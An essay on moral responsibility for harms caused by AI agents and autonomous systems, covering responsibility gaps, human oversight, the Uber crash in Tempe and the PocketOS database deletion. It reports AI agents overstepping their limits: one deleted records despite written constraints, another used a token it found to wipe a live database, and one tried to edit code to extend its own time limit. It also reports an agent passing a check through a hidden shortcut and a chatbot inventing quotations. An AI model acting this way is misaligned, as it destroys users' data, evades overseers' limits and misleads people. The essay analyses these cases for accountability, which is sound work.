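Matthias anticipated this reply. In a footnote, he grants that people can predict learning machines statistically, and imagines that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. They certainly don't explain why the lift left the executive on the 34th floor. But the software firm made one decision to run its agent a million times a day, and a failure rate is very relevant to that decision.

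He comes close to admitting this in another footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point", though it is arguably the main one for deciding whether builders are to blame.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, like throws of a die. Software failures often aren't. The refund agent, for example, made 3,400 wrong payments because of one misreading. Suppose the average stays at one failure per million tasks, but failures come only in batches of 3,400. The firm would then have one bad night every 3,400 days, or roughly every nine years, and the chance of one in the next ten days would be about 0.3 per cent. It could honestly say that it didn't expect trouble this month, but not that it never expected any, and a batch would do far more harm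 than a single failure.

For a developer whose model handles a thousand times as many tasks across many such firms, with the same failure rate and batch size, a bad night would happen somewhere every three or four days on average. The chance of at least one bad night within ten days would be about 95 per cent. These figures again assume that the batches are independent, which is doubtful when all the firms use the same model.

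The calculation also takes the failure rate as known, but builders have to estimate it. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would allow up to 300 failures in a million tasks, which the system may handle in a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use. A firm that tests only with last year's product codes won't learn how often the system fails on this year's, however many trials it runs.

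None of this proves that a builder is to blame. Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars this year, and most of us don't think this alone makes them wrongdoers. Blame depends on whether the risk was worth taking and what the builder did to reduce it.

### Blame for an earlier choice

People are reckless if they know about an unjustified risk and take it anyway. Launching the refund agent despite a warning about unknown codes would be reckless. People are negligent if they overlook a risk, or fail to guard against it, when a reasonable person in their position would have done better. An example would be never testing the agent on a new code, even though warehouses change their codes regularly. Nobody would have wanted customers to lose money in either case. Courts define negligence in more detail, but the moral idea is enough here.

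Both faults lie in decisions taken well before the harm. Philosophers use "tracing" to mean following blame back from an outcome a person could not control to an earlier choice they could. The usual example is a drunk driver whose reactions are too slow for him to stop for a cyclist. We blame him anyway, because he was sober when he drove to the bar and started drinking with no other way home.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She controls nothing during the seizure, but she knew about the risk when she got into the car, and the chapter concludes that her lack of control doesn't remove her responsibility. This case may be less clear than the drunk driver's because so much depends on what she knew. If she had ignored her doctor's advice not to drive, she is plainly to blame.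 If she had gone years without a seizure and her doctor had told her that it was safe to drive, many people would call the collision an accident. Under tracing, a person is only as much at fault for the outcome as they were for the earlier choice, so a driver whose drink somebody had spiked, and who made no bad choice, is not at fault.

Tracing undermines the first premise of Matthias's argument, or at least the way he applies it. He finds no control at the moment when the lifts leave the executive waiting, but the manufacturer had a good deal of control when it designed the lifts, tested them and decided to sell them. Matthias could reply that controlling the design of a learning machine is not the same as controlling what it becomes. That is true, but tracing also holds a drunk driver responsible for a drive he couldn't control, because he could control his earlier decision to drink.

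However, luck can affect how much people are blamed. If two people drive equally drunk and only one hits a cyclist, most people blame that driver more, and courts usually punish him more. This is hard to justify if blame should depend on what people control. The same problem arises if two software firms test equally badly but only one has a customer whose warehouse changes its codes.

### Risk, delegation and the chain of causes

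Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer replied to the gap theorists in 2017 by separating two kinds of argument. The causal arguments are that new technology connects people to outcomes in ways our ordinary ideas about accountability don't cover, and the epistemic arguments are that it deprives people of knowledge they would need to be accountable. The three philosophers conclude that causal arguments don't establish a real gap, either for autonomous machines or for harms to which many people contribute.

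That seems right about the refund agent. Its guess came between the software firm's decision and the customer's loss, but people are often held responsible for harm that comes through an intermediate cause, such as a dog they own. The arguments about what builders could know are more serious. Their strength depends on how much a person has to know to be responsible. If it is enough to know the kind of harm and roughly how often it happens, most builders know enough or could find out.

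Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) accepts Matthias and Sparrow's premise that responsibility requires control, and uses a demanding definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and in none in which she didn't. Suppose she sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She doesn't control whether it bombs a particular column of trucks, since in a slightly different situation it would have bombed another column, or nothing. But she does control whether there is a drone over the region that might bomb something.

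Himmelreich supports this with the case of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer starts the machine, and the first victim dies. The killer had no control over which victim would die, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason.

On this view, the commander is responsible for the risk but not, strictly speaking, for the bombing. Himmelreich reaches this result because three claims cannot all be true: that responsibility requires control, that she had no control over this bombing, and that she is responsible for it. Defenders of tracing reject the first claim, while Himmelreich rejects the third. His view deals well with luck, because two firms that took the same risk are responsible for the same thing. But a customer underpaid by 49 dollars might be annoyed to hear that the shop is responsible only for exposing her to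 the risk of underpayment. Himmelreich thinks that everyday statements such as "the killer is responsible for her death" may still be true, partly because the killer had control over the risk.

His argument does not show that the commander is to blame. The killer's machine was certain to kill somebody and served no good purpose, whereas a commander may take a small risk for a good reason. Himmelreich makes the same point about a mountain rescue in which the injured climber and one of the rangers die. The person who ordered the rescue must answer for it, but is blameworthy only if the decision was, for instance, negligent or reckless. The same would apply to a builder who released a system knowing that it would sometimes fail.

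Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, examines the hardest cases for holding people responsible, in which nobody foresaw the harm or was careless in failing to foresee it. In one example, a robot helps residents of a good care home stand up. Its makers developed it with gerontologists and physical therapists, and it adapts to each resident. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

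Porter accepts that people lacked the usual control and knowledge here, but argues that delegating the lifting to the robot is enough to connect them to the result. This applies both to the people who use the robot on the day and to those who designed and approved it for that job. She calls this connection "attributability", meaning that the harm is theirs in a way that makes it fair to assess them morally for it. Attributability alone doesn't make them blameworthy. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they gave no weight to moral values in judging the risk, or if the purpose of delegating the task didn't justify the risk to other people.

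The requirement of a good purpose applies even to a builder whom the other replies might excuse. A company could test a product thoroughly, estimate its failure rate correctly and warn every buyer, and still be wrong to sell it because the benefit was trivial and the possible harm was serious. Saving the wages of a few night clerks might justify some wrong refunds that the shop can correct the next day, but not the same number of wrongful evictions. The builders' inability to tell which families would lose their homes would not excuse them.

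Porter's account helps the injured resident less if the purpose was good and everyone was careful. The harm is then attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, but they are not to blame for it. Matthias could say that this is what he meant by a responsibility gap.

### The builder who took a reasonable risk

In their best reply, gap theorists accept nearly all of this. Suppose the software firm tested its agent on millions of realistic cases, including unknown codes, limited what the agent could pay, and told the shop honestly what the agent could not do. Then the agent failed in a way no competent engineer would have foreseen. Tracing leads back to the decision to release the agent, and that decision was right. The customers still lost money through conduct we might well have blamed a clerk for, and there is nobody to blame.

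Simpson and Müller defend the use of autonomous weapons, but they accept that sometimes nobody is to blame when a system fails. In their example, an engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is to blame if a bridge collapses, and so is a driver who takes a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because the money needed to make the bridge withstand such a flood could have done more good elsewhere. They call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level", which depends on how valuable the system is, what it would cost to make it safer, and who would suffer if it failed.

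With some products, a single failure is no evidence of whether the product is as safe as it should be. Simpson and Müller suppose that a malaria drug ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If a patient called Andy hallucinates, only the figures for everyone who has taken the drug can show whether it meets that standard. If it does, its maker is not to blame for Andy's hallucinations, because you can't blame people for not doing what they weren't required to do. The company may still owe him compensation.

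Simpson and Müller have a good argument, and it limits what anyone can infer from the failure rate. Because one task in ten million was almost certain to go wrong, the builder should have expected a failure. But this doesn't show that the builder should have prevented it, since a tolerance level allows for some failures. A critic has to show that the rate was too high, or that there was an affordable way to lower it.

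The standard can still be strict. For autonomous weapons, Simpson and Müller require the risk to civilians to be lower than it would be with human soldiers, and as low as is technologically feasible. Under a similar standard for refunds, the software firm would not be excused just because the agent made fewer mistakes over a year than the clerks it replaced. If one more line in the instructions would have made the agent stop at unknown codes, the firm could easily have reduced the risk further, so it would not have met the standard.

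Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think that such cases are not responsibility gaps. In their view, either the harm is blameless, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, developers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as machines that are riskier than is morally acceptable. The dispute is partly about the word "gap", because both sides can agree that the careful firm is not to blame but disagree about whether to call that a gap or an accident.

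The disagreement about responsibility gaps may partly reflect different ideas of what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the deadlock to this difference. Some writers, including Sparrow and Himmelreich, think that facts about people, such as how much control they had, make them responsible, and that our practices of blaming should follow those facts. Others think that the practices come first. Oimann and Tollon found nobody in the second group who believes in a responsibility gap, which makes sense, because people who hold this view can expect the practices to adapt to new machines.

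Blameless harm is much older than AI, as Matthias points out. He gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a slow radio link. Nobody is responsible, he says, and society bears the loss. To show that learning machines create a new problem, he has to show that they make such cases common. Sparrow has a similar burden, because he accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find anyone responsible. How common such cases are is an empirical question, and neither of them offers figures. Given the arguments about kinds of harm and failure rates, blameless cases are probably a minority of what goes wrong, but that is a guess, and it depends on how well builders do their work.

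Unpredictability therefore excuses some failures, but fewer than Matthias thought. The software firm is not to blame for failing to stop one particular payment during the night, because nobody could have known about it. Nor would it be to blame for a kind of failure that no competent engineer would have thought of, provided that it had tested the agent properly and the agent was worth the risk. But product codes change, and the firm should have known that its agent would eventually have to process a new one. Even a firm that deserves to be excused has to explain what happened. It also can't use the same excuse again, because by Friday afternoon the firm knows what its agent does with a new code.

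## What control people keep, and what a human supervisor can do

People at the shop and the software firm decided that the agent could pay refunds of up to 200 dollars at a time, which records it could read, and that it would run all night. They controlled the conditions in which the agent acted but not each action, so when it refunds a customer for her pan at three in the morning, nobody at either company decides the amount. Matthias says that the makers of learning machines lose control and his critics say that they keep it, but the two sides are often talking about different kinds of control.

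### Control over conditions

The main conditions are the system's goal, its permissions, the limits on how it may use them, where people use it, and the decision to switch it on. People still control most of these after deployment. The software firm wrote the agent's goal into its instructions and can rewrite them in an afternoon. The firm and the shop can each cut off the agent's access to the payment system. The shop chooses which returns the agent handles, and could let it handle saucepans but leave large catering orders to the staff. Every evening the shop also decides, if only by default, to leave the agent running. The model company can replace the model or stop supplying it.

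Developers that publish a model for anyone to download keep much less control over it because they can't recall the copies. Their last real chance to set conditions comes before release.

People give up the choice of how to reach the goal. Passi and Singh (2026) call this "delegated discretion" in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents for the research institute Data & Society. The shop delegates an action when it tells a clerk to pay a customer 60 dollars, but when it tells an agent to settle the night's returns, it also delegates the judgement of which procedure to follow, including what to do about a code that isn't on the list.

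People can control the conditions in which a system acts without controlling exactly what happens. Someone who opens a window controls whether it is open, though not which fly comes in, and Himmelreich's commander similarly controls whether there is a drone over the region. A defender of the responsibility gap can object that this control is too coarse to count. But some conditions work even when nobody can predict or understand the system. For example, a 200-dollar limit in the payment software stops a 900-dollar payment whatever led the agent to attempt it.

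A limit is only reliable if the agent can't get around it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an entrepreneur building a product with Replit's coding agent. He wrote his key constraints in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives. An agent may fail to follow a written instruction, but it can't delete records if the system doesn't give it permission to. Passi and Singh describe a similar problem with the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its testers had limited how long an experiment could run, and when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

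Builders and deployers set the conditions an AI system works under, so they can be responsible for a bad result even when they had no part in the action that led to it. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that they remain responsible for maintaining the limits on an agent's activity even if nobody anticipated what it did. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* adds that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended. An official who checks such a system's results one by one may approve them all without seeing the choice of objective or data that produced them.

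Still, being able to change the conditions only helps if someone notices a reason to do it. The shop could have switched the agent off at any time that night, but everyone who might have done it was asleep or on the phone. The usual remedy is to have a person watch the system and step in when it goes wrong.

### A person who watches

Laws and official guidance often require a human supervisor. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents on the subject, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if a person meaningfully reviews high-impact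 decisions.

Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms and found two flaws. First, most of the research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, and as a result, an agency may adopt a doubtful system it would otherwise have rejected if having a supervisor makes the system look safe. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the low-level employee who was supposed to catch the error.

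Human oversight can still be useful despite the first finding, because someone who can't catch errors reliably may still catch some. A clerk who stopped a third of the wrong refunds would have been well worth a night's wages. The danger is that other people will count on the clerk to stop the rest. Green would keep human oversight, but wants agencies to justify the use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. This would move most of the scrutiny from individual decisions to the conditions under which the algorithm is used.

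Green wrote mainly about algorithms that advise an official, such as a judge who sees a risk score before deciding on bail. An agent is harder to supervise because it often acts before anyone has checked its decision. If the warehouse changed its codes at nine in the evening, the refund agent made a wrong payment about every eleven seconds, mixed in with correct ones, until seven the next morning.

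Passi and Singh say that a supervisor needs four things: enough knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, meaningful control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. The shop's night clerk had none of these. Other supervisors can often intervene but lack the rest, because a company can add a pause button more easily than it can give a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", partly because they could interrupt at any point. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell when to press it.

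A full record of an AI system's work can be too long to help a supervisor check it. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log came to 7,230 words. Looking up the cities might have been a better way to check the answer than reading the log.

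Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. In a computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's procedure. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer that looked just as sound.

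The supervisor may also know less than the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts answer about 65 per cent of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading model scores roughly 94 per cent. A supervisor who disagrees with such a model about physics will often be wrong. This matters less for many other errors. A night clerk supervising an AI refund agent doesn't need to know more than the agent to notice that it has confused a pan with a teaspoon. The clerk can also notice that the night's total is five times the usual one, if someone shows the clerk the total.

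Human supervision can get worse as AI systems become more reliable. Passi and Singh point out that people become complacent when an agent nearly always works, and then miss the rare failure. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but argues that the Act relies on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know. A road accident is one of the best-documented examples of failed supervision.

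### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail. It looks for causes and doesn't assign blame or liability.

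Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary at first, then travelling along the next lane |
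| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary at first, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
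| 0.02 | – | Vasquez starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also couldn't assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

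Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no warning when it began. In that second, the car travelled about 60 feet. Afterwards, the system would brake firmly only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

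The Volvo came with its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17 of them, the factory system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been somewhat worse. But a British research group repeated the situation on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

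Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat because the factory braking was off and its own system's braking was limited. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had two people, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Some competitors, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, Fortune (2019) reported.

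Records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

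Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat and a rule against using phones, but its supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. In the eleven months up to February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

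The NTSB judged that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to guard against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. The report cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring in which people relied too much on automation, and concludes that humans are very bad at watching an automated system for failures.

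### Meaningful human control

A trained person could stop the car at any moment, so in one sense a human was in control. In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners wanted more than this nominal control and demanded "meaningful human control", but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, drawing on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will. Roughly, Fischer and Ravizza hold that people control what they do if their actions come from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

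Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over a machine. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action, so an unattended system can meet both. A system can also fail both even when someone is at the controls.

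The car in Tempe failed the tracking condition. Everyone at Uber had an overriding reason not to hit pedestrians, including those who cross in the wrong place. Uber trained its operators to look out for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way. But the software couldn't respond to that reason, because its designers had given it no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross there. After the crash, they added one and made the system keep an object's history when its classification changed. When Uber ran newer software on a simulation of the crash, the system braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This was Uber's own test, but it suggests that the designers could have supplied the missing response.

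One objection to the tracking condition is that people have many reasons, and a system may respond to one by neglecting another. When the car held back the brakes for a second, it did something its engineers had a reason to want, since sudden braking can also be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say that unnecessary braking caused these, but it would be reasonable to worry about it. To decide whether the car responded to the *relevant* reasons, we must already know how to weigh a false alarm against a failure to brake, which is much of what we wanted to learn from the theory. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, have tried to make the condition more specific for cars that switch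 between human and automated driving. In the Tempe case the answer seems fairly clear, since it is hard to justify a delay that left everything to the operator without warning her.

Another objection to the tracing condition is that a company could meet it too easily. Vasquez had three weeks of training, had completed the route 73 times, and knew her job was to watch the road. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. If the condition requires only one person who understands the system and their own role, Uber may have met it by training her, and any company could meet it by finding one employee to pass an exam and take the blame.

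Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that being able to intervene may not be enough for meaningful control if a person lacks the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances. If the research on complacency is right, few people could watch a nearly faultless system for hours and still react within two seconds. This reply defends the condition but makes it very demanding, because it would rule out many arrangements in which a person watches a reliable machine. That seems right for systems that leave only seconds to react, but a supervisor who has an hour to spot an odd total is in a much better position.

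It is also doubtful that anyone above Vasquez met the condition. The people who designed the braking delay relied on an attentive operator, and others at the company made attention less likely by removing the second operator. Each group may have fully understood its own decision, but according to the NTSB's findings, the company as a whole did not adequately recognise how the two decisions would combine.

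### The moral crumple zone

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Meyer (2019) reported, but the criminal case took five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the decision on charges to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter to them, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she didn't explain why. Polk returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video of the collision probably didn't show it accurately.

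Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected to charging her but not her employer or the carmaker. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had left the business by then. It announced in 2020 that it was selling its self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

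The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to an operator in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over what the system did, and this protects the system and the company behind it.

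The lawyers at the sentencing in effect argued over whether this was such a case. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) quotes Vasquez's lawyer as saying that, without a second employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would not be reasonable if the alert, which came a fifth of a second before the impact, had been her first chance to act. But she would have had several seconds if she had been watching.

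Elish's term fits the night clerk at the shop almost perfectly, because the clerk couldn't see the problem or stop it. It fits Vasquez less well. She had a clear view and a working brake, and Uber had told her not to use her phone. The show was already playing when the car reached a public road, so boredom after a dull hour doesn't fully explain her distraction. Her lawyers said that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. If so, some of the distraction came from her employer. But she had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and the tablet's data didn't match her account.

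The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency, and 73 trips round the same route may well have made watching a television show seem harmless. But she still chose to watch it, and like the drunk driver, she made that choice before the danger arose. If she had instead put her phone away, watched the road for 19 minutes and lost concentration for the last five seconds, the crash would have been just as bad for Herzberg, but convicting the operator would be much harder to defend.

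Vasquez's fault doesn't clear Uber, which had good reason to expect this kind of failure. It employed 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 using their phones. It could have put a second person in the car or checked the videos without knowing who would look away next, or when. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The outcome resembles a crumple zone because the only person convicted was the one who failed to act in the last few seconds, while those who had set the conditions faced no charges.

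After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for too long. Arizona didn't change its rules, so when the NTSB published its report in November 2019, another company could still legally test its cars there the way Uber had.

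## How responsibility is shared among developers, integrators, approvers and users

The people involved with the refund agent work for three companies, and each can truthfully say that the failure also depended on someone else's mistake. The software firm left out an instruction about unknown codes, the head of customer service approved the launch, and nobody told the warehouse that a machine was reading its labels.

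In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused that person. He rejected putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter. He also rejected putting it on the whole organisation, because that treats an official who protested like one who went along.

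### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers, and all four still apply to AI agents.

One barrier to assigning responsibility is that many parties can contribute to the same failure. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Anthropic had made the language model, Cursor had built the coding tool around it, and Railway hosted the database. PocketOS had left an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file where the agent could find it.

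Bugs also make it harder to hold people responsible, because programmers regard them as inevitable and it seems odd to blame anyone for something inevitable. People now talk the same way about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. In February 2026, the news site Ars Technica attributed several quotations to a programmer, Scott Shambaugh, who had never said or written them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot made some up. Ars Technica later admitted that AI had fabricated them. But if everybody knows that chatbots invent quotations, writers have a reason to check them, and the writers of this article could have done so with one email to Shambaugh.

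People also blame the computer. Most headlines about PocketOS described an AI that had gone rogue, according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). When the company's founder asked the agent what had happened, it produced a written confession. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Headlines about a rogue agent leave out the people who gave it that access.

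Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability: software companies claim the rights of an owner but disclaim the duties. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for individuals are a typical example. The company kept all rights in its services but supplied them "as is", and it capped its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the customer had paid in the past year. Such terms affect who pays but not who was careless, and consumer law sometimes overrides them.

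### What each party knows

Sharing responsibility among many parties is harder because they know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft, describes how knowledge is split along the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models. Companies that adapt a model for a particular purpose know the setting, but are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Firms that deploy the system best understand the task and the consequences of failure, but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain.

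In the refund case, the model company might know that its model tends to guess when a list contains no match, but not that anyone is using it to pay refunds for saucepans. The software firm knows that the agent reads codes and pays without asking. The shop knows that the warehouse changes its codes every spring. Nobody knew all three facts, which together would have been enough to predict the trouble.

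Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may never be told about a risk it has to manage. A supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, or may not know about it. The risk may also come from how several parts interact, so that it doesn't exist until somebody puts them together.

If one party knows something that another needs in order to prevent harm and can't easily find out, it should tell them in a form they can use. Most of what the parties owe one another follows from this principle. The model company should tell the software firm that the model guesses at missing codes. A warning that "the model may make mistakes" isn't enough, because it doesn't suggest any precaution. The software firm should tell the shop what the agent can do without asking and which situations nobody has tested. The shop should tell the software firm how the codes change and what a wrong refund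 costs a customer. After the launch, the shop should also pass on complaints, since the software firm won't otherwise learn that its agent confuses pans with teaspoons.

The head of customer service, as the approver, may know less about the agent than anybody, but she can refuse to launch it until the others answer her questions. Her job included reading the test results and asking what the tests had left out. If she asked and the software firm misled her, she is less to blame and the firm is more to blame. If she didn't ask, her ignorance is partly her own fault.

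Some risks are unknown to everyone because they arise only when the parts are combined. Sharing information wouldn't reveal them, so someone has to test the assembled system. That duty falls most naturally on the software firm, since the integrator is usually the first to have all the parts, but the shop would have to supply real codes for the test.

Reed and colleagues would keep the firm that uses the system mainly responsible, but would also hold its suppliers responsible according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They object to putting the whole burden on one party because it would then be liable for things it can neither know nor control. This is less of a problem for large buyers. A bank that will have to pay for its supplier's mistakes has a strong reason to demand information, and enough money to get it. A kitchenware shop has the same reason, but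 a model company is unlikely to answer its requests.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The two companies at the centre of the PocketOS case have each published an account of it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when three months of data were still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered all the data. Both companies had a reputation to protect, but they agree on most of the facts.

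The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the whole process took nine seconds.

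The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

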